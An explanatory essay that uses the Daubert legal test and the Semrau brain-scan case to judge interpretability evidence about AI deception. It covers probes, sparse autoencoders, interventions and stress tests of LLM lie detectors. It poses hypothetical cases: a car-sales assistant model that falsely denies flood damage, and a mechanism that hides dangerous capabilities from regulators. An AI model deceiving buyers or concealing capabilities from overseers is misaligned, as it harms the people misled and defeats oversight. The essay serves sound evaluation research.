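# Daubert reliability factors as a template for judging AI interpretability evidence

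## What the Daubert test asks and what interpretability tools measure

The Daubert standard is the test US federal judges apply when a party objects to an expert witness. It is named after the 1993 Supreme Court decision Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, and its best-known part is a list of five questions about the expert's method. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network, mostly by recording and altering the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Developers and outside researchers now offer interpretability findings as evidence about how an AI model behaves, and sometimes about what it is trying to do. Much like a judge with an expert witness, an auditor or regulator who receives such a finding has to decide whether to rely on a method they could not have carried out themselves.

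### Why courts screen experts

Ordinary witnesses testify about what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions on matters outside common knowledge. Jurors often need those opinions, but a juror who needs a toxicologist to explain a study will have trouble noticing if the toxicologist has misread it. The judge therefore rules first on admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider the testimony at all. If the testimony is admitted, the jury decides its weight, which is how much it counts. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (National Academies, 2025), a chapter of a science manual for federal judges, describes the judge as a gatekeeper who admits only reliable expert testimony.

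For about seventy years, the dominant test for admitting scientific evidence came from Frye v. United States (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Under Frye, a judge essentially had to decide only how widely scientists in the relevant field accepted a method, although deciding which field was relevant could be hard.

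In Daubert, the plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier epidemiological studies. The trial court excluded this evidence because scientists did not generally accept such methods for establishing causation. The Supreme Court unanimously held that general acceptance was the wrong test. Rule 702, the Federal Rule of Evidence on expert testimony, had been in force since 1975 and did not mention general acceptance. It did refer to "scientific knowledge", which the Court interpreted to mean that trial judges must ensure expert testimony is reliable. Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented from that part of the ruling and complained that it would require judges to become "amateur scientists".

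The new test was more flexible than Frye, though experts did not always fare better under it. When the case went back to the appeals court, the court again rejected the Bendectin experts' testimony. They had done their causation research for the lawsuit, nobody had peer reviewed it, and they had not explained their methodology. The court wrote that it had received "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability."

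### Rule 702 and the five factors

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), puts the burden on the proponent, the party that offers the evidence. The witness must be qualified, and the proponent must show that four things are more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the expert has enough facts or data to go on;
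- (c) the principles and methods behind the testimony are reliable;
- (d) the opinion stays within what those methods, reliably applied to this particular case, can support.

An amendment in 2023 wrote the standard of proof into the rule and tightened requirement (d). The five Daubert factors mostly concern requirement (c):

1. whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
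2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential error rate;
4. whether standards exist, and whether someone maintains them, to control how people use it;
5. whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

Courts often count four factors instead of five because they combine the error rate with the standards. The fifth factor, general acceptance, comes from the earlier Frye test. None of the five is decisive alone, and the official committee note in the U.S. Code lists other considerations that judges have used, such as whether the expert accounted for obvious alternative explanations.

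The Supreme Court later held in General Electric v. Joiner (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion when too great an "analytical gap" separates it from the data. Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999) extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including testimony based on skill or experience, and let the judge decide which factors fit.

In United States v. Gissantaner (2021), an appeals court applied the Daubert factors to DNA software. Police had found a gun in the drawer of the defendant's roommate, with DNA from several people on the handle. A program called STRmix calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1 in favour of the defendant having contributed DNA. The trial judge excluded the result, and the appeals court reversed that decision. According to the National Academies, the court went through all five factors. Laboratories had tested STRmix on DNA mixtures they had made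 themselves, so they knew whose DNA was in each one. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had been written about the program. It correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1% of the time. A national association of forensic laboratories had issued standards for such software, and the FBI and many other government laboratories used STRmix.

The figure of 49 million to 1 in that case is the program's output for one sample, and it would look just as impressive if the program were worthless. The 99.1% figure is a reason to take that output seriously, because it comes from checking the program against known answers. Interpretability tools can also produce impressive-looking outputs, which need the same kind of support.

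A proponent of expert testimony has to show that the method is reliable, but does not have to show that the conclusion is correct. This bar is lower than a newcomer might expect. According to the 2000 committee note, the rejection of expert testimony remained "the exception rather than the rule" after Daubert.

### Activations and probes

A language model breaks text into small pieces and passes them through many layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each piece, often thousands of them, called activations. Anyone who has the model's files and can run it can see all the activations, but can't tell what they mean by reading the raw numbers. Interpretability tools turn activations into statements in words.

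Suppose a used-car dealer uses a language model as a sales assistant. The model's instructions include a car's inspection record, which lists flood damage. A buyer asks whether the car has ever been damaged, and the model says no. The transcript shows that the answer was false, but it doesn't show why the model gave it.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, here whether an answer is deceptive. They collect answers that they have already labelled honest or deceptive, record the activations for each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The commonest kind is the linear probe:

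score = w·x + b

In the formula, x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The product w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the list had only three entries, with x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, then w·x would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and adding b would give a score of 1. The user then compares the score with a threshold, which somebody has to choose. For the same activations, the probe flags the car answer as deceptive if the threshold is 0 but not if it is 1.5.

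To illustrate the usual measures of such a detector, suppose the probe gives two answers known to be deceptive scores of 1 and 0.4, and two honest ones scores of 0.6 and −0.8. At a threshold of 0, it flags both deceptive answers, a true positive rate of 100%, and one honest answer, a false positive rate of 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers these rates to 50% and 0%. Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In this example, the deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

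### Sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe can find only the concepts its makers looked for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach, which starts from a human concept and searches the network for it, with "reverse engineering", which takes the network apart first and then tries to explain what the parts do. The most popular tool for reverse engineering is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

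An SAE is a small second network. Its first layer turns the activations x into a much longer list f, and its second layer uses f to rebuild x as closely as it can. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many non-zero entries in f, so only a few of perhaps many thousands are active for any given text. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the activations. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly, guess what those texts have in common, and attach a label. A direction or unit with such a label is a feature. For the car answer, the active features might include ones labelled "vehicles", "water damage", "polite refusal" and "concealing information".

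The labels are hypotheses, and the list is incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a 16-million-entry SAE's reconstruction of them. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstruction had lost a good deal of what GPT-4 was computing. Sharkey and colleagues also report that SAEs trained on general text tended to have no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did have one. So if no "concealing information" feature activates on the car answer, that is only weak evidence that nothing was concealed. A readable label doesn't prove much either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites work that found interpretable features even in SAEs trained on random models. Its own result is that in many settings where probes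 built on SAE features had seemed to help, they did not beat stronger baselines.

Probes and SAEs both observe. An intervention changes the activations on purpose, to see whether the model's behaviour changes with them. Researchers can remove a component, replace it with the activations from another run (this is activation patching) or add more of it (steering). In the car example they could take the probe's direction w and subtract from x whatever part of it lies along w:

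x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

After this, w·x′ is zero and the probe's score drops from 1 to −1. The drop follows from the arithmetic and proves nothing, so the evidence has to come from the model's new answer to the buyer. If that answer mentions the flood, and removing other directions of similar size has no such effect, the researchers have some reason to think this direction helped produce the false answer. If the new answer still denies the damage, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use in answering, or the model may contain a second copy of that information elsewhere.

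### What such evidence can support

Researchers who present results like these may be making any of three claims, and the wording does not always show which.

The weakest claim is that the model *represents* something, meaning that its activations carry information about, for example, whether an answer conflicts with the inspection record. A probe that works on fresh examples supports this claim but does not show that the model uses the information. Sharkey and colleagues write in a section heading that probes detect "correlations, rather than causal variables".

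A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the information, so that its answer would have been different without it. Interventions are the natural evidence for this claim. The same distinction applies to SAE features, because a label based on the texts that activate a feature may not accurately describe how the feature affects the model's output. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an automated system that describes features by both their inputs and their effects on outputs, and finds that the two descriptions often differ.

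The strongest claim is about a *disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including untested ones. "This model is deceptive" is such a claim. This is usually the kind of claim a regulator cares about, and it is the hardest to support. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that, on the standard philosophical view, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and to lie is to assert something one does not believe. Jokes, fiction, role play and mistakes all produce false statements that are not lies. The sales assistant, for example, may have misread the record, or the dealer's instructions may have told it to play a character in a training exercise. It is also highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions in the relevant sense.

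On a weaker definition, which works for some purposes, a model is deceptive whenever its outputs reliably mislead people. But Williams and colleagues point out that those who argue for looking inside the model assume its internal states matter to whether it is deceiving anyone. If only behaviour mattered, transcripts would be enough to show whether the model is deceptive, and a probe would be at most a convenience.

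Research on "lie detection" in language models shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell showed that they could decode from a model's activations whether a statement was true, in a paper titled "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The title makes the third claim, but the evidence was for the first. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that the probes generalised badly, and that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce appropriate behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and ran interventions to test for such use, which was real progress from the first claim to the second.

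*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025), a position paper, credits methods such as activation patching with "causal insight into internal failures, including deceptive or misaligned reasoning". Patching can show that a component changes the output, but calling the component deceptive takes a further judgment. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with three imagined mechanisms. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. All three suppress information that the model holds, so a standard analysis might flag them as the same thing, though only the first is a reason for alarm.

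In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a trial judge had been wrong to let an expert testify to the precise location of a defendant's phone, because the technology could place a phone only within a general area. The method was acceptable for showing that general area. Similarly, a probe with an excellent AUROC may be good evidence that a model represents a conflict with the record but poor evidence that the model is a liar.

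### Evidence about a model and evidence from a model

Most legal writing on AI and Daubert is about AI output that a party offers in an ordinary trial, such as a facial match or a damages estimate. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) applies the Daubert factors to such output and notes, among other concerns, that trade secrets may restrict peer review. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists questions for judges to ask about it, beginning with whether the model is being used for its intended purpose. Proposed Rule 707, reproduced in McLane's *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert. All of these treat the AI system as the instrument in a dispute about something else, such as a crime or a contract, whereas interpretability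 evidence uses a probe or an SAE as the instrument in a dispute about the AI system itself.

A model's statements about itself are closer to testimony than to measurement. An example is the sales assistant's reply when an investigator asks whether it meant to mislead the buyer. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced such statements, mainly about consciousness, through the training of small open models. Šekrst holds that a self-report is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the system that produces it and depends on the state it describes. No system in the study met both conditions. The finding applies equally to denials, so a model's claim that it has no hidden aims would need the same check as a confession.

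### Who plays which part

The courtroom roles carry over fairly well to interpretability evidence. The proponent is normally the developer, who publishes a system card (a document of test results for a model) or a risk report (its argument that the model is safe enough) and wants the reader to accept a conclusion. The judge is whoever decides whether the evidence may count, which could be an outside auditor, a regulator or the company's own safety board. The same body usually also acts as fact-finder, which is the jury's job in many trials. There is often no opposing party. Outside critics may want to take that role, but they seldom have the access to a model's internals that they would need to test the developer's findings.

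*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines one version of this arrangement. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation on how the system reaches its decisions, and a conformity assessment body may have to judge the filing. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would file the same statement. The tool was circuit discovery, which looks for the set of components that carries out a task. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Luis had lunch, and Luis passed the salt to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, using only settings from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim, and the claims disagreed in 73.2% of pairs. Fixing the most influential choice, the evaluation metric, lowered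 this only to 59.4%. The study covers one task on one old, small model, and larger models may behave differently. Still, a body that received only one of these analyses could not tell how easily a second analyst could have filed a different claim.

The Daubert comparison is an analogy. Rule 702 binds federal judges but not safety boards or European assessment bodies, and no court appears to have applied the Daubert factors to a probe or an SAE feature. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) applies the same five factors to a related technology, the hidden watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and finds that the error rate is the critical weakness. It also argues that unstable error rates and missing standards matter under any framework with similar criteria, whatever the jurisdiction.

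The Daubert analogy is weakest on the original reason for screening experts. Courts do it partly to protect jurors who cannot judge the science and have to reach a verdict on what they hear. An AI auditor may know the science well, can ask for another experiment, and can run the same model on the same input a thousand times with one component altered. A regulator with a small staff and an approaching launch date is in a position much closer to the juror's.

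## United States v. Semrau: how a court judged brain-scan lie detection

In *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on something close to a deception probe, a brain scan that a defendant offered as evidence of his own honesty. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee, was on trial for healthcare fraud. The trial court kept the scan from the jury, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that decision in an opinion by Judge Jane Stranch. She relied heavily on the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010), in which magistrate judge Tu Pham reviewed the evidence after a two-day hearing.

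### The charges

Semrau owned two companies that provided psychiatric care to nursing-home patients and billed Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, for the visits. Each bill carried a code for the type of service, which determined the payment. The psychiatrists usually circled one code on their log sheets, and Semrau's staff billed under another that paid more. In July 2003 Medicare cut its Mississippi payment for the original code from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, the company began billing the same visits there under a code that paid $45. Prosecutors also accused Semrau of charging separately for AIMS tests, which check patients for involuntary movements, although he knew they were part of a regular visit.

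Using the wrong billing code is fraud only if it is deliberate. Semrau argued that the codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from an insurer's telephone helpline. The case therefore depended largely on his intent, for which billing records are only indirect evidence. In late 2009 his lawyer contacted Steven Laken, the chief executive of Cephos, a Massachusetts company that sold brain-scan lie detection. Laken had co-written six articles on the subject, and Cephos held a patent naming him as the inventor of one version of the method. He tested Semrau for free and acknowledged that Cephos could profit if courts began to admit such tests.

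### How Laken turned a scan into a lie test

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use oxygen, and blood that carries oxygen behaves differently in a magnetic field from blood that has given it up. The scanner detects small changes in the balance between the two, known as the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* lists age and medication among the other things that affect blood flow. The signal is informative only by comparison, so researchers compare it between a task and a control state.

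From about 2003, Laken and a small group of researchers scanned volunteers who had just carried out a pretend theft. In the standard version, the volunteer "stole" either a ring or a watch and then denied taking either, so one denial was a lie and the other was true, and the researchers knew which was which. Volunteers could usually earn a modest sum, such as fifty dollars, if their lie went undetected. From these and other studies, Laken's group identified the three regions on the right side of the brain that were most consistently active during lies, though other laboratories had found other regions more predictive. The procedure resembles training a probe, since in both cases researchers start with known lies and truths and look for an internal signal that separates them.

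Laken prepared three kinds of question for Semrau. Neutral questions, such as "Is today Tuesday?", supplied the baseline. Control questions, such as "Have you ever lied to a court?", filled gaps in the scan and did not count towards the result. Specific incident questions, such as "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?", dealt with the charges, and Laken wrote them with Semrau's lawyer. Semrau read the questions in advance and practised on a computer.

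In the scanner, a display flashed the questions in random order. Semrau had to answer the neutral and control questions truthfully, but each incident question came with an instruction either to lie or to tell the truth. For example, Semrau maintained his innocence, so if he was instructed to lie about cheating Medicare, he would have had to answer yes.

### The three scans

Semrau had two scans of about sixteen minutes each on 30 December 2009, starting at around 6 a.m. Laken's analysis found him "not deceptive" in the first, which dealt with the billing codes, and "being deceptive" in the second, which dealt with the AIMS tests.

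Semrau had mentioned some fatigue after the first scan, and after the second he complained that he was very tired and had trouble reading the long questions. Laken suspected that this had affected the result. One study had reported a concern that accuracy fell by almost 25 percentage points as people became tired. Laken wrote shorter questions about the AIMS tests and scanned Semrau again on 12 January, at seven in the evening. The result was "not deceptive", and Laken told the court that this third test was "more valid" than the second. He concluded in his report that Semrau's brain showed he was telling the truth on both subjects.

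Fatigue could plausibly explain a bad result, but Laken had applied that explanation only to the scan that his client, Semrau, had failed. Under cross-examination, he accepted that fatigue might also have made the first scan, which Semrau had passed, inaccurate.

### The accuracy figures

Laken testified that studies had found the method 86% to 97% accurate. (Pham's report gives the range as 86% to 93%.) Laken conceded on cross-examination that accuracy had fallen unexpectedly to 71% in a 2009 study he co-authored.

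Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2009) tried to get closer to a real investigation in *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime*. One group of volunteers damaged and stole compact discs that held incriminating video footage. The other group did not, and both groups denied sabotaging any evidence. All the volunteers also took the simpler ring-and-watch test, on which the method detected the lie in 25 of 36 people. The researchers reported the sabotage results only for people on whom the simpler test had worked. Among those the computer could classify, it correctly identified all nine saboteurs but only five of the fifteen innocent people.

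The true positive rate was therefore 100% and the false positive rate 67%. Overall, the method was right about 14 of 24 people, or 58%. The 71% that the court heard is much closer to the ring-and-watch result of 69%. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show that all the errors were false positives. Kozel and colleagues concluded that the test might help to rule a suspect out but not to rule one in, because every liar had failed it and so had most of the innocent.

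This was the best argument for Semrau, because if liars never pass, a pass is strong evidence of honesty. But the evidence that liars never pass came from only nine people, and a test that missed one liar in five would still catch all nine about 13% of the time.

Laken's report on the third scan went much further, describing such a finding as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". Taken literally, the claim is uninformative, because a finding of truthfulness about a truthful person cannot be wrong. Laken presumably meant that no liar in his studies had passed, but that claim depends on the small numbers above.

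The opinion gives two incompatible false-positive rates for the test. Stranch first reports testimony that the method mistakes truthful people for liars 60% to 70% of the time, which matches the ten out of fifteen in the sabotage study. Stranch then cites a 2009 study in which the method recognised truthful people as truthful just 6% of the time, a false-positive rate of 94%. The 6% may come from Semrau's own score on the failed scan, which, according to a footnote in Pham's report, "placed him at '6% Specificity'". If so, it applied to that particular score and not to the test in general.

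Laken also used the number in his written report to state that a "deceptive" result in someone who claims to be truthful is correct only 6% of the time, which made the failed scan look almost meaningless. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the prosecution, called this inference "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect", since it confuses the rate at which truthful people fail a test with the chance that someone who fails it is truthful. He objected more broadly that Laken's error rates came from "almost no data" and from conditions unlike either the real world or Semrau's examination.

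### The Daubert factors

The Sixth Circuit reviewed whether the trial court had abused its discretion by excluding the brain-scan evidence, and did not decide for itself whether brain scans can detect lies. It could not consider research published after the hearing, so it ruled only that exclusion was reasonable on the evidence available in 2010. The court used the four-factor version of the Daubert list.

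Pham found that the testing and peer review factors favoured Semrau. Researchers could test the theory behind the method, had done so to some extent in the laboratory, and had published the results in journals. But a footnote in Pham's report shows how thin this research was. The thirteen studies done between 2001 and 2008 had five to thirty-one subjects each, and in only three did researchers try to tell lies from truth within an individual. The others compared group averages, which cannot show how many individuals followed the pattern. On appeal, the government did not dispute Pham's findings on these two factors but pointed out that most of the supporting research came from Laken himself.

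*More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a forensic-science law blog, criticises the courts for giving the method any credit for being testable and published. A prediction that the moon will turn into green cheese in 2075 is also testable, but that is no reason to believe it. Publication likewise counts for little until someone looks at what the articles found and how other scientists reacted. This criticism seems right, since the sabotage study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and its most important result was a false positive rate of 67%.

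The error rate counted against Semrau because Pham found it unclear even in the laboratory and unknown for real cases. Semrau argued on appeal that Pham had invented the distinction between the two settings. Stranch answered that courts had long drawn it for handwriting analysis and polygraphs, and that Laken himself had warned, in an article he co-wrote, that its scenario "did not equal the level of jeopardy that exists in real-world testing". She also doubted that anyone could ever measure the real-world rate, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying.

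The standards factor also weighed against admitting the evidence. Pham found no controlling standards for real-life examinations and concluded that Laken had apparently "violated his own protocols" with the third scan, in a passage reproduced in Yarkoni (2010), *fMRI, not coming to a courtroom near you so soon after all*. Stranch's reasoning on this factor is less convincing. She thought the lack of real-world testing undermined the standards too. *More on Semrau* argues that a laboratory can have a clear protocol for collecting and interpreting data whether or not its experiments are realistic.

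The most damaging evidence on general acceptance came from Laken's own side. Three of his fellow researchers, two of them scientific advisers to Cephos, had sent the court sworn statements supporting the method. But in 2008 the same three had written that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection". Pham gave their statements little weight, partly because the prosecution had no chance to question the researchers, and noted that even in those statements none of them claimed the method was ready for real use.

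### How Semrau's test differed from the research

Rule 702 required Laken not only to have a good method but also to have applied it well in this case. Semrau was 63, while the subjects in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50. Laken had seen no effect of age within that range and assumed there would be none beyond it, but he conceded that the technology's performance on a 63-year-old was "unknown". The volunteers had denied a pretend theft they had just committed, with a little money at stake, while Semrau was answering questions about years of business decisions and faced prison if the jury did not believe him. Laken knew of no research on what he called a "long-term lie".

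The third scan troubled the court most. None of the studies Laken cited included a second examination of someone who had failed the first. Stranch called the procedure a "best two out of three re-test" and repeated Pham's point that a fourth scan might have come out "deceptive" again. She was particularly concerned that Laken had defended the retest by citing the method's false positives, because the same excuse could justify scanning anyone repeatedly until they passed. If a liar had a one-in-five chance of passing any single scan and the scans were independent, allowing up to three attempts would raise the chance of at least one pass to 49%.

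Laken had what Stranch called "plausible sounding explanations" for why these differences did not matter. Stranch concluded that scientists were uncertain about this, and that asking jurors to decide it was more likely to confuse than help them.

### Exclusion under Rule 403

The court gave a second, independent reason for exclusion under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Pham had found three problems under this rule, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion.

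The first problem was that the defence had arranged the test without telling the prosecution, which therefore could not observe it or submit questions. Semrau also risked nothing by taking it, because his side would never have released a failed test. The second problem was that the defence offered the results only to support Semrau's credibility. Deciding whether a witness is credible is the jury's job, and the Sixth Circuit had already held in polygraph cases that lie-detector results offered only for this purpose are highly prejudicial. Both objections would apply even to a very accurate test.

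The third problem was that the result covered all of Semrau's answers together. At the hearing, the prosecutor read out individual questions from the first scan and asked whether Semrau had answered each one truthfully. Laken said he did not know. He agreed that Semrau could have lied on some of the important questions and still passed, and he could not say how many lies would change the result. He described a man who failed the test and then confessed to his partner that he had lied on one question out of twenty, but Laken said he did not know whether that was the man's only lie.

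The jury had to decide on dozens of separate acts, so an overall finding about Semrau's truthfulness was of little use to it. Stranch observed that an overall finding of "not deceptive" was fully consistent with guilt on a small part of the charges. After a twelve-day trial, the jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud involving the billing codes, the subject of the scan he had passed at the first attempt. It acquitted him of every charge about the AIMS tests, the subject of the scan he had first failed. These verdicts do not test the scanner's accuracy, because a verdict does not prove what Semrau believed.

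In a footnote, Stranch called the prospect of brain-scan lie detection in criminal trials "undoubtedly intriguing and, perhaps, a little scary", and accepted that a future judge might find some such technology reliable enough to admit.

### Other courts and what followed

Around the same time, two state courts applying the older Frye test of general acceptance excluded similar evidence. In Wilson v. Corestaff Services (2010), an employment case in Brooklyn, the plaintiff offered a Cephos report to show that her main witness was truthful. The judge excluded it without a hearing, mainly because credibility was a matter for the jury, and added that even a cursory look at the literature showed that scientists did not accept the method as reliable. In Maryland v. Smith (2012), a murder case, the defendant offered scans from a rival company, No Lie MRI. The judge excluded them after three days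 of argument and evidence, and noted that the experts disagreed.

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025) adds that a party in a 2009 San Diego custody case asked to introduce such evidence and then withdrew the request. Laken testified in Semrau that a South Carolina court had once heard such testimony after a conviction, but Pham could not determine how the court had used it, and nobody seems to have challenged it. As far as the National Academies know, no court has admitted fMRI lie detection, and they found no reported attempts since 2012. Cephos later stopped selling the service.

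Lawyers still offer brain scans for purposes other than lie detection, and one of the difficulties in Semrau has come up again. According to Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases*, the defence in Commonwealth v. Chism (2025) used a scan of a 14-year-old's brain structure to argue that he had not understood right from wrong when he killed. The highest court in Massachusetts noted that a scan taken long after a crime cannot show what was happening in the brain at the time, and that the comparison brains did not match the defendant's age.

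### Counterparts in AI probes

Some of the problems with Semrau's scans do not apply to AI. A model does not get tired, and an outside party with access can repeat a probe reading on the same recorded answer, whereas the prosecution could not repeat Semrau's scans in this way. Most of the court's other concerns have fairly direct counterparts in AI.

| Feature of the Semrau case | Counterpart in a deception probe |
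|---|---|
| Volunteers lied because researchers told them to | Researchers train the probe on false answers that they instructed a model to give |
| Subjects were 18 to 50, and Semrau was 63 | A developer trains the probe on one model or kind of text and uses it on another |
| The method caught every liar in one study but also flagged most innocent people | A developer reports a high true positive rate without the false positive rate |
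| Laken retested Semrau after a "deceptive" result | A developer changes the probe, threshold or prompts after an unwelcome result |
| The result covered all the answers together | A developer averages the score over a whole conversation and cannot say which statement was deceptive |
| The inventor and seller of the method ran the test, and the prosecution did not know of it | A developer tests its own model with its own probe, and no outsider takes part |

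## Testability: what would prove an interpretability claim wrong

The first Daubert factor, in the Supreme Court's wording, is whether a technique "can be (and has been) tested". It does not cover whether the technique passed a test that it could have failed. Pham gave credit to brain-scan lie detection on this factor despite the false positives in the sabotage study.

Researchers with access to a model can test almost any interpretability claim about it, but a test is useful only if a false claim would probably fail it. For example, subtracting a probe's direction and checking whether the probe's score falls is not a useful test, because the arithmetic guarantees a fall even if the claim is false.

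### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose a developer reports that "this direction represents deception". The sentence has at least three readings, and each predicts something different.

| Reading | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Fresh deceptive answers score higher along the direction than honest ones | The scores follow something else once researchers separate it from deception |
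| Causal role | Removing the direction makes the model deceive less, and adding it makes the model deceive more | Behaviour stays the same, or random directions of the same size change it as much |
| Role in new settings | Both predictions hold for kinds of deception that were absent from the training data | The direction works only on deception like that in the training data |

The prediction about new settings often fails. For example, a detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly, but performed close to chance on uninstructed deception.

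### Why a probe can read what the model ignores

If the car's inspection record is in the prompt, a probe may recover "flood damage" from a late layer even if nothing after that layer uses it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses, and testing those hypotheses by other means.

Long lists of activations also make it easy to fit a formula by luck. With 4,096 activations per example, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any set of 4,000 examples, even with labels assigned by coin toss. Testing on fresh examples exposes this kind of luck, but it doesn't expose a probe that has learned some other property that accompanies deception in those examples too.

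### Control tasks and baselines

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. To test probes that predict a word's part of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same type of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the accuracies on the real task and the control task selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, whereas one that scores 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33 points and is the better evidence. A similar control for a deception probe would give each topic a random label and keep it the same in training and testing.

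Another check is to run the whole method on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method does equally well there, its success comes from the input text or from the method itself. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list the lack of such checks among the field's common pitfalls and advise auditors to make sure that results get worse on random models and with scrambled labels.

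A reviewer can also ask whether the text alone would have been enough to get the same result. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined probes that detect malicious requests rather than lies. Simple methods based on short runs of words did about as well as the probes. Controlled experiments showed that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions, not what makes a request harmful.

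### What lie detectors tracked instead of lies

The most useful tests compare the claim with a specific rival explanation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work this way. Three models answered factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The study used 15 such personas and collected 8,916 answers in total.

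In the first test, each answer was paired with the prompt that had produced it. Most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built three datasets in which the true answer was at a disadvantage in some other way. In one, the true answer was the less likely continuation of the text. In another, it broke a formatting instruction. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gave either "(13)" or "[11]".

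The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the older probes and a new one the researchers built. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | True answer less likely | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
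| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements of fact in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every older probe failed at least one of the three extra datasets. The last column suggests that many had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The new probe's training data included prompts that demanded wrong answers, so its perfect score in that column is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 is better evidence, because its training data did not include the personas. There are probably other rival explanations that nobody has tested. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three extra datasets but only 0.171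 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

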